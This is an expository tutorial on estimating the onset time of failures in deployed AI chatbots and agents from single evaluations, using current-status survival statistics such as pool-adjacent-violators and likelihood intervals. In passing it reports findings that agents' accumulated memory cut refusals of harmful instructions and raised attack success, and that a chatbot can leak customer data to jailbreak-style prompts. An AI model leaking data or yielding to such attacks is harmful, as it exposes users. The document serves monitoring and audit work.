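# Estimating when deployed AI models begin to fail from one-off evaluations

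## What one evaluation says about when a failure began

An evaluation of a deployed AI model tests the live system on a particular day for a given vulnerability or harmful behaviour, such as leaking private data or writing malware when the request is phrased as fiction. The result shows whether the system had the failure that day, but not when the failure began. The start date matters for working out how many users the failure affected, which update to undo, and how soon to test the next system.

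Suppose a company launches a customer-service chatbot and an outside team evaluates it once, 90 days later. The chatbot fails because certain wording gets it to reveal another customer's order history. The result shows only that the failure began sometime between day 0 and day 90. It would be the same whether the fault was present at launch or introduced by an update the evening before the evaluation.

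### Onset times and partial knowledge of them

A deployment is one running AI system, made up of a model with its prompts, tools and filters. Its onset time, T, is the time from launch until it first has the failure in question. Its evaluation age, C, is the time from launch until someone evaluates it. The status is the evaluation's yes-or-no result. If the test is accurate, a fail means that T ≤ C. For the chatbot, C is 90, so we know only that T ≤ 90.

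Statisticians call the time of an event censored when it is only partly known. If each unit is checked once, and the check shows only whether the event has happened yet, they call the results current status data. Jewell and van der Laan (2002), in *Current Status Data*, describe this as an extreme form of interval censoring, in which the only information about the event time T is whether it exceeds a random, independent monitoring time C. *Valid and Approximately Valid Confidence Intervals for Current Status Data* (2018) gives the example of a cancer experiment in which researchers must kill a mouse to learn whether it has the disease, so they can check each mouse only once. An AI evaluator could often test the model again, so the limit of one check tends to come from budget or access.

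| Observation | How it arises for a deployment | What it establishes about T |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A log fixes the onset at day 41 | T = 41 |
| Right-censored | Continuous monitoring finds no failure up to day 90, then stops | T > 90 |
| Interval-censored | The deployment passes on day 60 and fails on day 90 | 60 < T ≤ 90 |
| Current status | One evaluation, on day 90 | T ≤ 90 after a fail, T > 90 after a pass |

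Repeated clinic visits produce interval censoring. In an example from *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022), a patient's biomarker is negative at month 2 and positive at month 5, so the event happened between the two visits. Without the visit at month 2, we would know only that it happened by month 5. *Interval censored recursive forests* (2019) treats current status data as this kind of case, with a single monitoring time. Right-censored data are much richer, because they include a failure date for every unit that fails during follow-up, and only the survivors' records are incomplete. In *Efficient Inference for Time-to-Event Outcomes by Integrating Right-Censored and Current Status Data*, Li and Li (2025) call current status data, which contain no failure dates, a snapshot by comparison.

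Two functions describe the distribution of the onset time T across a population of deployments. The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), is the share that has not failed by age t, and F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the share that has. The hazard, h(t), is the rate at which deployments that have not yet failed begin to fail. *survivalGPU* (2026), a paper on software for survival analysis, gives its usual definition as the limit of P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t)/Δ as Δ shrinks to zero. For deployments that are sound at launch, S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du), so the survival function and the hazard determine each other.

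Very different hazards can produce the same day-90 result. At a constant hazard of 0.5% a day, 36% of deployments fail by day 90, and half of those have failed by about day 40. If the hazard is instead zero for 80 days and 4.5% a day for the next ten, 36% still fail by day 90, but all of them fail after day 80. An evaluator who tested a thousand deployments, all on day 90, would expect about 360 failures in either case and could not tell the two apart.

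### What can begin when the weights stay the same

A deployed language model's weights, the numbers that training produced, usually stay fixed until the developer ships a new version. Such a model can still acquire a failure in three ways, and T means something different in each.

A failure can begin when the system around the model changes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a changed tool schema, an updated document collection or an overbroad permission can undermine an otherwise capable model. In their hypothetical example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it, although no component has failed on its own.

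Memory can have the same effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it accumulated memory, which reached the model only as extra text in its context. When the agent used the largest Qwen3 coding model, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *MemEvoBench* (2026) instead removed an evolved memory, and attack success dropped substantially. That memory was constructed for the experiment, so the result traces the failure to the memory but doesn't show how often memories from real use cause such failures.

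Outsiders may not see such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of their outputs. Fine-tuning, a lower-precision numerical format, different hardware or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) can all shift those probabilities. The team flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes were spread evenly at that rate, about a fifth of 90-day windows would contain at least one. This estimate is rough, because rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none across 19 OpenAI endpoints, and no provider confirmed the details of a change. A shift in output probabilities also need not be a new failure. But some changes clearly matter, and Chauvin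 and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt.

A system can begin to fail without changing if its inputs change. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, list among the causes of failure adversarial attacks and distribution shift, in which the operating environment no longer resembles the training data. For example, customers might start writing to the chatbot in a language it handles badly, or somebody might publish a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round safety training, on day 70. The failure then begins when the environment changes, and whether an evaluation detects it depends on the test. Apart from chance, an unchanged system gets the same result on an unchanged test whenever it is run, so any failure on that test must date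 from launch. An evaluator who uses prompts from before launch would therefore miss the jailbreak on day 90 just as on day 1.

Finally, a weakness present from launch can become known later. In software security, a program's label changes when someone reports a flaw in it, even though its code stays the same. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) therefore tests vulnerability detectors with only the labels available at each date, based for instance on when a database published the flaw. If failure means having the weakness, the chatbot with the jailbreak has T = 0. If failure means having a weakness that the public can exploit, T = 70. Either definition is acceptable, but a data set that mixes them will produce a curve that partly reflects ageing systems and partly reflects the progress of attackers.

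### Onset, first harm, detection and disclosure

Suppose that on day 20 an update gives the chatbot a database tool without a permission check. This is the onset, so T is day 20, even though the first harmful act comes on day 35, when a customer receives somebody else's address. The evaluation detects the failure on day 90, and the company discloses it in a notice to its customers on day 120.

The later dates are easier to find but can be far from the onset. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents. In 19 of them, no alert fired, and people found the failure through an audit, manual review or complaint. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 117 days between the start of an incident and its date in the database, among incidents for which both dates were known. The start date there is the day the harm began, which corresponds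 to day 35 in the example, so the onset may be even earlier.

### A threshold and a population

Language models answer with some randomness, so even a system that generally works well may occasionally produce a harmful reply. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a joke that would make a grandfather laugh. The first replies may be safe, but if the request is repeated enough times, the model can eventually produce a joke that marginalises a minority.

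This makes "has the failure" too vague to date. Suppose the chatbot leaks a record in one attempt out of 10,000. A test of 100 attempts would catch at least one leak 1% of the time, and a test of 10,000 attempts would catch one 63% of the time. If one leak counts as a failure, the apparent onset depends on how many attempts the evaluator runs. A usable definition specifies a failure rate and a test. For example, the chatbot has the failure if more than 1% of its replies to a given set of prompts, at given settings, contain another customer's data. T is then the first day on which the deployment's underlying rate on that test exceeds 1%.

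Reliability engineers make much the same demand. Hong and colleagues define reliability in terms of failure, time and environment, and Pan and colleagues add that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer apply once a prompt, tool or model changes. The threshold also has to exceed the system's normal variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported that the same version of a GPT model gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they asked again. A threshold within that range of variation could turn a pass into a fail even if the system hadn't changed.

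Even a well-defined status from one deployment cannot support an estimate of timing. Any onset distribution that puts all its probability before day 90 fits the chatbot's result perfectly. An estimate needs many units, which may be deployments, successive versions of a system or separate behaviours. Imagine 200 similar deployments, with 50 evaluated at each of four ages:

| Evaluation age | Share that fails |
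|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% |
| 60 days | 20% |
| 90 days | 40% |
| 120 days | 50% |

Each deployment gets only one evaluation, but the shares that fail estimate F at four ages. The rise from 20% to 40% suggests that a fifth of all deployments began to fail between day 60 and day 90. If a deployment fails its evaluation on day 90, the chance that it began to fail after day 60 is therefore (0.40 − 0.20)/0.40, or one half. This probability describes deployments like the chatbot, and one-off evaluations can't date the chatbot's own failure much more precisely. The estimators used here go back to 1955.

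Units have to be inspected at different ages. Li and Li consider the special case in which every unit is inspected at the same age, which reduces the data to the share of units that have failed by then. The same problem arises when an evaluator tests one chatbot for 300 behaviours on day 90, because all 300 statuses are recorded at the same age.

### Calendar time, attempts and task length

So far, time has meant days since launch. Hong and colleagues suggest that, for many AI systems, the amount of use (such as the number of calls to an algorithm or the miles a self-driving car covers) may be a better scale than calendar time. Studies of language models have used several time scales, and a hazard on one scale does not carry over to another.

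Davidov and colleagues define "time-to-unsafe-sampling" as the number of responses a model generates to a prompt until the first unsafe one. If each response is unsafe with the same probability p, independently of the others, this number follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. When the sampling budget runs out before an unsafe response appears, the observation is right-censored. Other work counts conversation turns or the steps of an agent, a model that acts through tools. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that under adversarial questioning, the conversations with the most drift lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, while those with the least lasted a median of roughly eight, the point at which observation stopped. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also limits observation, following each agent for at most 20 steps.

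How long a model takes to fail for the first time depends partly on how much traffic it gets. If a model gives an unsafe reply once in a million responses, the first should appear within a day or so at a million responses a day, but after 1,000 days on average at a thousand a day. The model is the same in both cases and hasn't changed since launch, so the date of the first unsafe reply doesn't show when the weakness arose.

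The third clock is task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, summarises an agent's performance by its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent might have a constant hazard per minute of human working time. The horizon would then be a half-life, and the horizon for 80% success should be about a third as long, since log 0.8/log 0.5 is 0.32. A score on a 60-minute task resembles a current status observation at age 60 minutes, because a fail shows that the agent went wrong during the task but not at what point. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve of success against task length is not enough on its own to determine whether the hazard falls as a task goes on. Task length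 is also separate from time since launch, so an agent may fail most long tasks on its first day in service and do no worse a year later.

### Four assumptions

Estimating the calendar dates when failures began from one-off evaluations requires four assumptions. First, evaluation timing must be independent of when the deployment failed, which is not the case if complaints prompt the test. Second, the hazard must be stationary, meaning that at a given age it is the same whatever the calendar date, so systems launched in January and in June face equal risk on their sixtieth day. Third, failure must be irreversible, meaning that once it begins it lasts until the evaluation, so a system that passes cannot have had an earlier fault that somebody patched. Fourth, the test must be accurate, with high sensitivity (the chance that it detects a failure that is present) and high specificity (the chance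 that it passes a system without one).

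## Estimating onset times from one evaluation per deployment

Suppose an auditor evaluates 200 similar chatbots once each, 40 at each of five ages:

| Evaluation age | Evaluated | Failures | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 3 months | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 6 months | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 9 months | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 12 months | 40 | 20 | 50% |

If the four assumptions from the previous section also hold, the 200 statuses are enough to estimate F at the five ages. To learn anything about the rest of the curve, the auditor has to assume something about its shape.

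### The likelihood

The likelihood of a curve F is the probability of getting exactly these statuses if F were the true onset distribution. A deployment with evaluation age c fails its evaluation when T ≤ c, so

P(fail | C = c) = P(T ≤ c | C = c) = P(T ≤ c) = F(c).

The middle step uses independent evaluation timing. If complaints had prompted the evaluation, knowing that C = c would change the probability that T ≤ c, and the step would be wrong. A pass has probability 1 − F(c). Write Δᵢ = 1 if deployment i fails and Δᵢ = 0 if it passes. Multiplying over all the deployments gives

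L(F) = ∏ F(Cᵢ)^Δᵢ × [1 − F(Cᵢ)]^(1 − Δᵢ).

In the example, the four failures and 36 passes at month 1 contribute F(1)⁴ × [1 − F(1)]³⁶ to the likelihood, and each other age contributes a similar factor. How the auditor spread the evaluations over the ages adds only a factor that does not involve F, so it does not affect which curve fits best.

Groeneboom (2025) points out in *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring* that this likelihood depends on F only through its values at the evaluation ages. For example, F could climb steadily between month 3 and month 6, or stay flat until the last day of month 6 and then jump. If these two curves agree at all five evaluation ages, they have the same likelihood, and no amount of data at those ages will distinguish them.

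In the extreme case, an auditor evaluates all 200 chatbots at month 12 and finds 100 failures. The likelihood is then F(12)¹⁰⁰ × [1 − F(12)]¹⁰⁰, which is largest at F(12) = 0.5. This estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points, compared with 15 points when only 40 chatbots reach that age. But, as with the thousand deployments tested on day 90, the auditor can't tell when the failures began.

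### Pooling adjacent violators

The best estimate of F at each age, considered separately, is the share of deployments that fail at that age. But F is the share that has failed so far, so it cannot decrease with age, and the observed shares drop from 30% at month 6 to 25% at month 9. With samples of 40, month 9 would show fewer failures than month 6 roughly one time in eight by chance, even if the hazard were constant at about 5% a month.

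The nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator is the curve with the highest likelihood among all curves that never fall. It assumes nothing else about the shape. To find it, the auditor can use the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which takes a minute by hand:

1. Start at the youngest age. The estimates 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 are in order, so leave them alone.
2. The next share, 0.25, is below 0.30. Merge the two ages into one block with 12 + 10 = 22 failures among 80 deployments, which gives 0.275.
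3. Look back. The block's 0.275 is still above the 0.15 at month 3, so no further merging is necessary. If it had fallen below 0.15, month 3 would have joined the block too.
4. Move on. The share at month 12 is 0.50, which is above 0.275.

The estimates are therefore 0.10, 0.15, 0.275, 0.275 and 0.50. Averaging is the right way to merge the two groups because the likelihood has a single peak, at the forbidden combination of F(6) = 0.30 and F(9) = 0.25. So the best permitted combination has F(6) = F(9), and the best common value is the overall share of failures in the two groups. Merging lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.13.

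A graph of the running total of failures against the running total of evaluations gives the same answer. Its points are (0, 0), (40, 4), (80, 10), (120, 22), (160, 32) and (200, 52). The estimate at each age is the slope of a string stretched tightly beneath these points from the first to the last. Statisticians call the string's path the greatest convex minorant. Between 80 and 160 evaluations, the string passes just under the point (120, 22), with a slope of 22/80.

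The method also works when every unit is evaluated at a different age. *Estimation and Testing with Current Status Data* (Wellner, 2006) gives an example with five units whose statuses, in order of age, are fail, pass, fail, fail, pass. Pooling the first two gives 0.5 and pooling the other three gives 0.67, so the five observations produce a curve with two steps. Groeneboom shows that this curve also minimises the sum of squared differences between F and the statuses, with fail coded as 1 and pass as 0. This equivalence no longer holds when each unit has two evaluations, and nobody has yet worked out the general large-sample distribution of the maximum likelihood estimator for that case.

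The flat stretch from month 6 to month 9 means only that the data show no sign of a rise, and some chatbots may still have begun to fail in those three months. Paulon, Müller and Sal Y Rosas (2020), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Bivariate Survival Regression for Current Status Data*, found long flat stretches in a study of recurrent infections with 1,832 follow-up visits and called them clinically implausible. In simulated data on 200 patients, the estimator likewise put most of the onsets near the two ends of the observed range. A parametric model of the correct form did no better. However, part of that error may arise because the simulated patients tended to visit soon after their symptoms began, which violates the assumption of independent evaluation timing.

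### Where the method comes from

According to *Global Rates of Convergence of the MLE for Multivariate Interval Censoring* (2012), Ayer and colleagues were the first to derive the estimator. Their paper appeared in 1955, three years before Kaplan and Meier published what became the standard estimator for right-censored data. *Cumulative distribution function estimation under interval censoring case 1* (2008) gives demography as a source of early examples. Groeneboom and Wellner described the estimator's large-sample behavior in a 1992 book. Much of the later work concerns confidence intervals.

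Epidemiologists use the method for infections that leave lasting immunity, because one blood test shows whether a person has ever been infected. *Confidence Intervals for Current Status Data* (Banerjee and Wellner, 2005) analyses rubella immunity tests from March 1988 on 230 Austrian males. Austria vaccinated girls but not boys, so immunity in a male meant a past infection. The estimated share with immunity jumps from 57% at age 12 to 86% at age 13.

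Everyone in that study took the test in the same month, so their ages varied only because their birth dates did. An auditor could similarly evaluate a fleet of chatbots in one week and estimate a curve, as long as their launch dates differed. The curve would then depend heavily on stationarity, because any difference in age would also be a difference in launch date.

### Two medians from the same data

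The median onset time is the age by which half of all deployments have failed. The nonparametric estimate first reaches 50% at month 12, so its median is 12 months. With one fewer failure at that age, the estimate would have been 47.5%, too low to give a median. Allowing for sampling error, F(12) could be from about 35% to 65%, while F(9) is almost certainly below 50%. The median is therefore almost certainly later than month 9, but the data set no upper limit on it.

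A parametric model gives a more definite answer by assuming a formula for the curve. The simplest is a constant hazard λ, for which F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt). Putting this into the likelihood and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

Σ dⱼtⱼ / (exp(λtⱼ) − 1) = Σ (nⱼ − dⱼ)tⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number evaluated at age tⱼ and dⱼ is the number of those that failed. The right-hand side is the total age of the deployments that passed, which is 816 months here. The equation has no closed-form solution, but trial and error soon gives λ ≈ 0.0515 a month. The median is then log 2/0.0515, or about 13.5 months.

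The medians differ because the nonparametric estimate at month 12 equals the share of failures at that age, 20 out of 40, while the constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, which is fitted to all five ages. The curve predicts about 15 failures at month 9, but the auditor found ten. That low count lowers the curve, so it reaches only 46% at month 12 and crosses 50% six weeks after the oldest evaluation.

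The figure of 13.5 months is an extrapolation, because no chatbot in the data is older than 12 months and the figure assumes that the hazard stays at 5% a month beyond that age. A constant hazard fits the first year acceptably. Comparing its predictions with the counts at all five ages gives a chi-squared statistic of about 5.1 on four degrees of freedom. But other curves also fit the first year, and their predictions differ after that.

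The usual next step is the Weibull model, F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/b)^a), where b sets the time scale and a sets the shape. The hazard rises with age if a is above 1, falls if a is below 1, and is constant if a = 1. For the auditor's data, the best fit has a ≈ 0.76, with a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 1.17. Although this interval includes a constant hazard, the best-fitting Weibull curve puts the median onset time at 16.5 months. A falling hazard need not mean that individual chatbots become safer with age, because differences between chatbots can produce the same pattern.

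| Method | F(1) | F(6) | F(12) | F(24) | Median onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric | 10% | 27.5% | 50% | No estimate | 12 months |
| Constant hazard | 5% | 27% | 46% | 71% | 13.5 months |
| Weibull | 8% | 28% | 42% | 60% | 16.5 months |

The three curves are almost equal at month 6, near the middle of the data, but by month 24 the two models differ by 11 percentage points.

Both models also imply that every deployment fails eventually. If half of the chatbots had no such weakness and never would, F would level off at 50% and the auditor's data would look much the same. Medical statisticians meet this problem when some patients are cured. *Cure-rate estimation under Case-1 interval censoring* shows that with current status data, the nonparametric estimate at the oldest age does not converge to the true share of units that ever fail as the sample grows, although the corresponding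 estimate from right-censored data does. For instance, when every unit has its own evaluation age and the oldest unit has failed, the estimate at that unit's age is 100%, whatever happened to the rest.

### Dating failures by their evaluations

Recording each failure as starting on the day the evaluation found it dates onsets too late, because the failure could have begun at any time since deployment. In the example, this method puts 4 onsets at month 1, 6 at month 3, 12 at month 6, 10 at month 9 and 20 at month 12, an average of 8.2 months. If the hazard was constant at 0.0515, the same 52 failures began after 3.7 months on average, and a failure found at month 12 had typically been present for more than six months.

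The mistake also distorts the whole curve. Suppose the auditor enters these dates into the Kaplan–Meier estimator, with the passes as right-censored observations. The estimator then counts all 200 chatbots as under observation during month 1, with only four failures, so F(1) comes out at 2% instead of 10%. The other 160 chatbots contribute no failures at month 1 only because nobody evaluated them then. At month 12 the estimate is too high. The 20 failures found then built up over the whole year, but the calculation treats them as new failures among the last 40 survivors, so F(12) comes out at 63% instead of 50%. The plotted curve would show a jump in failures at the end of the first year that the auditing schedule had created.

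The false dates give 52 failures in 1,240 months of observation, so a constant hazard fitted to them is 0.042 a month. This estimate is nearly a fifth too low because the time after each hidden onset counts as time without a failure.

Using the midpoint between launch and evaluation would bring the average down to 4.1 months, close to 3.7. The midpoint works here because a low constant hazard spreads onsets almost evenly over the interval. But if all the failures begin between day 80 and day 90, an auditor who evaluates on day 90 and uses midpoints will date them all to day 45, at least 35 days too early. Using the likelihood avoids this problem because it doesn't require dating individual failures.

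### Eight times the data for half the error

If the auditor knew the exact onset date for every chatbot, all 200 would help to estimate F(6), because each date shows whether that chatbot had begun to fail by month 6. The error would shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of deployments, so halving it would take four times as many deployments. The error shrinks at the same rate with right-censored data.

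With one evaluation per deployment and ages spread continuously over the year, hardly any chatbot is evaluated at exactly six months. The estimate for month 6 therefore has to use chatbots evaluated at nearby ages, say within h months. Their number is proportional to nh, so the random error is about 1/√(nh). But F changes across the window, which adds a bias of roughly h. A wider window reduces the random error and increases the bias. The two balance when 1/√(nh) = h, which gives h = n^(−1/3) and an error of the same order. Pooling adjacent violators automatically produces windows of about this width.

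The error shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes 2³ = 8 times the data. *Estimators for the interval censoring problem* (2011) gives this cube-root rate as the minimax rate for current status data, so no other method can guarantee a faster one under the same conditions. According to *Likelihood Based Inference for Current Status Data on a Grid* (Tang, Banerjee and Kosorok, 2012), smoothing the estimate cannot improve the rate unless one assumes that F is smoother than a once-differentiable curve.

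Banerjee and Wellner's simulations closely match the prediction. They drew onset times and evaluation ages from the same exponential distribution and estimated F at the true median. The average length of their preferred 95% interval was 0.390 with 100 units and 0.198 with 800. A sample of 100 exact onset times would give an interval of about 0.196, so in that setting 800 one-off evaluations provide about as much information on F at the median as 100 onset dates from logs.

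The median itself is harder to estimate precisely. If their results are rescaled so that the true median is 12 months, their average interval for it was nearly 14 months long with 100 units and still about seven months long with 800.

More exactly, Banerjee and Wellner give the large-sample error of the estimate at age t as n^(−1/3) times a constant times a random variable Z, where the constant is

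[4 f(t) F(t) (1 − F(t)) / g(t)]^(1/3).

Here f(t) is the density of onsets at age t, which is the slope of F, and g(t) is the density of evaluation ages at t. The estimate is less accurate where F is steep, because F then differs more between nearby ages, and more accurate where evaluations are dense. Z follows Chernoff's distribution, which is the distribution of the location of the highest point of a continuous-time random walk minus a parabola. It is symmetric like the normal distribution but has a different shape, so 95% confidence intervals can't use the usual 1.96 standard errors.

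Assuming a parametric form restores the faster rate. The constant-hazard fit uses all 200 chatbots to estimate a single number, and gives F(12) as 46% with a margin of 9 points. Using only the 40 evaluations at age 12 gives 50% with a margin of 15 points. The narrower margin is useful only if the hazard is constant.

### Evaluations at a few fixed ages

The cube-root rate does not apply if all the evaluations fall at a few ages fixed in advance. As the auditor adds chatbots to the five groups, the error in each share shrinks at the ordinary rate of 1/√n. If F really rises from one age to the next, the shares also end up in the right order, and pooling then changes nothing. But the auditor learns nothing about the months in between. With 20,000 chatbots instead of 200, the auditor would know F(9) and F(12) to within about a percentage point or two, but still could not tell when between month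 9 and month 12 the extra failures began.

Real schedules often lie in between, for example with evaluations in every week of a year. Tang and colleagues showed that the distribution of the estimate then depends on how fast the number of distinct ages grows with the sample size n. If it grows more slowly than the cube root of n, the estimate at each age behaves like a simple proportion and the normal distribution applies. If it grows faster, the estimates at neighbouring ages influence each other and Chernoff's distribution applies. If it grows at the same rate as the cube root of n, a third family of distributions applies.

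These results concern growth rates, so they do not classify any single data set. But the auditor has five ages, which is close to the cube root of 200 (5.8) and suggests a borderline case. The pooling of months 6 and 9 also suggests this. Tang and colleagues recommend always using the boundary distribution, because it approaches the other two when the ages are very sparse or very dense. In their simulations with 100, 300 and 500 units, nominal 95% intervals from this procedure contained the true value between 91% and 95% of the time.

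### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Analysts who distrust a formula for the error often use the bootstrap. They draw n records at random from the data, with replacement, recompute the estimate, repeat this a thousand times and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. This works when deployments are evaluated at a few fixed ages, with many deployments at each, but when evaluation ages are continuous it gives the wrong margin however large the sample.

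As the formula above shows, the true error at age t depends on how steeply F rises there. The bootstrap treats the original estimate as the truth, but that estimate is a step function, flat almost everywhere and vertical at the jumps. Resampling from it therefore cannot reproduce the behaviour of a curve with a steady slope. Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2017) explain in *The nonparametric bootstrap for the current status model* that the random variation in the original sample stays in the bootstrap results instead of cancelling out, so their distribution differs from the one the analyst needs.

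Several other methods do work. Banerjee and Wellner use a likelihood-ratio test. To test whether F(6) could be 40%, they find the best-fitting non-decreasing curve that passes through 40% at month 6 and compare its likelihood with that of the unrestricted estimate. The interval for F(6) contains every value for which the drop in likelihood is below a cut-off. This cut-off is the same whatever the true curve and the evaluation schedule, so they don't need to estimate f or g.

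The likelihood intervals performed best in their simulations. With 100 units, these intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. Intervals based on Chernoff's distribution contained it 89% of the time when f and g were estimated by smoothing, and 84% when f and g were estimated by fitting Weibull models, even though the data came from a Weibull distribution.

The gap was much wider for a curve that rose from 25% to 75% within half a percent of the time range. Midway through the rise, with 200 units, the likelihood intervals still had 95% coverage, compared with 71% for the Chernoff intervals and 59% for intervals from subsampling, a variant of the bootstrap that uses smaller samples. This matters for AI systems because an update at a fixed age, such as the end of a trial period, could make many deployments fail almost at once.

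### Smoothing

A staircase is an odd description of how failures build up, and it gives no usable estimate of the hazard, which is zero on every step and infinite at every jump. *Maximum Smoothed Likelihood Estimation and Smoothed Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Groeneboom, Jongbloed and Witte, 2010) therefore replaces each jump with a gradual rise over a chosen width, called the bandwidth. It then estimates the density of onsets and the hazard from the slope of the resulting curve.

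Smoothing also makes the error shrink faster as n grows, provided the slope of F changes gradually. The bias from averaging across a window of width h then falls from about h to about h², and the best achievable error becomes n^(−2/5). Halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data instead of eight times. The smoothed estimate has a normal distribution in large samples, and Groeneboom and Hendrickx prove that the ordinary bootstrap is valid for it. Their R package, curstatCI, computes the confidence intervals.

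The extra assumption can be false for deployed systems. Suppose a content filter's licence lapses exactly six months after launch in every deployment. F then jumps at month 6, but a smoothed curve would spread those failures over the neighbouring months and show the hazard rising before any licence had lapsed. Smoothing can also mislead when there are few distinct ages. A smooth line through the auditor's five estimates would look more informative than the staircase, but its shape between those ages would come from the bandwidth. Paulon and colleagues instead combine a Bayesian prior that favours smoother distributions with an explicit model of how visits depend on symptoms. In their simulation, this recovered the true curve better than the standard estimator, but it requires the analyst to know how the evaluations came about.

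### Adding covariates

The auditor may also know how the chatbots differ, such as which ones can query a customer database. A regression model estimates how such a characteristic, or covariate, changes the onset distribution. The most common model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that database access multiplies the hazard by the same factor r at every age. The survival function with access is then S₁(t) = S₀(t)^r, where S₀ is the survival function without it. The likelihood has the same form as before, except that F now depends on each deployment's covariates.

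Suppose half of the 40 chatbots have database access, and 12 of these 20 fail at month 12, compared with 8 of the 20 without access. Then r = log 0.4/log 0.6, or about 1.8, so access raises the hazard by about 80%. This calculation uses only one evaluation age, so under proportional hazards an auditor who tests everything on the same day can still estimate which kinds of deployment fail faster, even though the data contain no information on when the failures began. With so few chatbots, the estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 4.5.

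The auditor cannot check the assumption that the ratio is constant if all the chatbots are evaluated at the same age. If database access causes failures only in the first month, the true ratio is high at first and then drops to 1, and the figure of 1.8 is wrong for both periods. If the evaluations cover several ages, the auditor can estimate the ratio separately at each age and see whether it stays roughly constant. But with 40 chatbots at each age, only a very large change in the ratio would stand out from the noise.

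## What happens when evaluations, deployments and failures are not independent

The auditor's likelihood multiplied 200 probabilities, one per chatbot, and used F(c) as the chance that a chatbot evaluated at age c has failed. This is correct only if failed chatbots are as likely to be evaluated as sound ones, companies don't withdraw the failed ones first, and the chatbots fail independently. Selective evaluation or withdrawal biases the estimate, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Failures that coincide don't necessarily bias the estimate, but they make it much less certain than the usual formulas indicate.

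### Evaluations prompted by complaints

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 chatbots that have all been deployed for six months, and 300 of them have failed. Customers complain about 150 of the failed ones, and the auditor evaluates all of those. The auditor then evaluates a random fifth of the other 850, which on average adds 30 failed chatbots and 140 sound ones. A failed chatbot therefore has a 0.6 chance of being evaluated, and a sound one has a 0.2 chance. Of the 320 chatbots evaluated, 180 (56%) have failed, compared with 30% of all the vendor's chatbots.

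Fitting a constant hazard to the 56% failure share at month 6 gives 13.8% a month, which is 2.3 times the 5.9% implied by the true share. With ten times as many chatbots, the auditor would get the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

Selection multiplies the observed odds of failure by k, the probability that a failed deployment is evaluated divided by the probability that a sound one is. Here the true odds are 3 to 7 and k is 3, so the observed odds are 9 to 7, a failure rate of 56%.

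If k is the same at every age, the observed curve still rises whenever F does, and nothing in its shape reveals k. Jewell and van der Laan (2004), in *Case-control current status data*, studied samples that researchers draw separately from failed and sound units. They showed that such data identify the onset distribution only up to a one-parameter family of curves, and k can serve as the parameter. The auditor's 200 statuses from the previous section fit every column of this table equally well:

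| Evaluation age | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 3 months | 26% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| 6 months | 43% | 27.5% | 16% | 11% |
| 9 months | 43% | 27.5% | 16% | 11% |
| 12 months | 67% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Values of k below 1 are also plausible. For example, an operator who suspects a fault might put off an outside evaluation until they have fixed it.

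Complaints also affect how soon an evaluation follows the onset. Suppose customers always notice the failure within a week, and the auditor tests only after a complaint. Every evaluation then finds a failure, and the standard estimator puts F at 100% from the youngest evaluated age onwards. But each evaluation takes place within about a week of the onset, so treating its date as the onset date would be nearly right, although this was a serious mistake under independent timing. An analyst has to know what prompted the evaluations to choose between the two methods.

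### Failed deployments that leave before the evaluation

Now suppose the vendor withdraws half of the 300 failed chatbots before month 6, and the auditor evaluates every chatbot still running. Of the 850 that remain, 150 have failed, or about 18%. This is the same error with k = 0.5, and the fitted constant hazard is a little over half the true one.

Withdrawal usually takes time, so it also distorts the shape of the curve. Suppose the hazard is a constant 5% a month and operators withdraw failed deployments at a rate of 20% a month, so that a failed deployment keeps running for five months on average. By month 12, 45% of all deployments have failed, but only 22% of those still running have. By month 24, the figures are 70% and 24%. The share among running deployments never exceeds 25%, which is the hazard divided by the withdrawal rate. An auditor could easily conclude that three quarters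 of deployments are immune, even though all of them eventually fail.

Statisticians who study lifetimes face a related problem called left truncation. *Nonidentifiability in the presence of factorization for truncated data*, by Vakulenko-Lagun, Qian and colleagues, describes samples that include a unit only if it lasts beyond some entry time, so they often overrepresent long-lived units. The deployed models that an auditor finds running today are such a sample.

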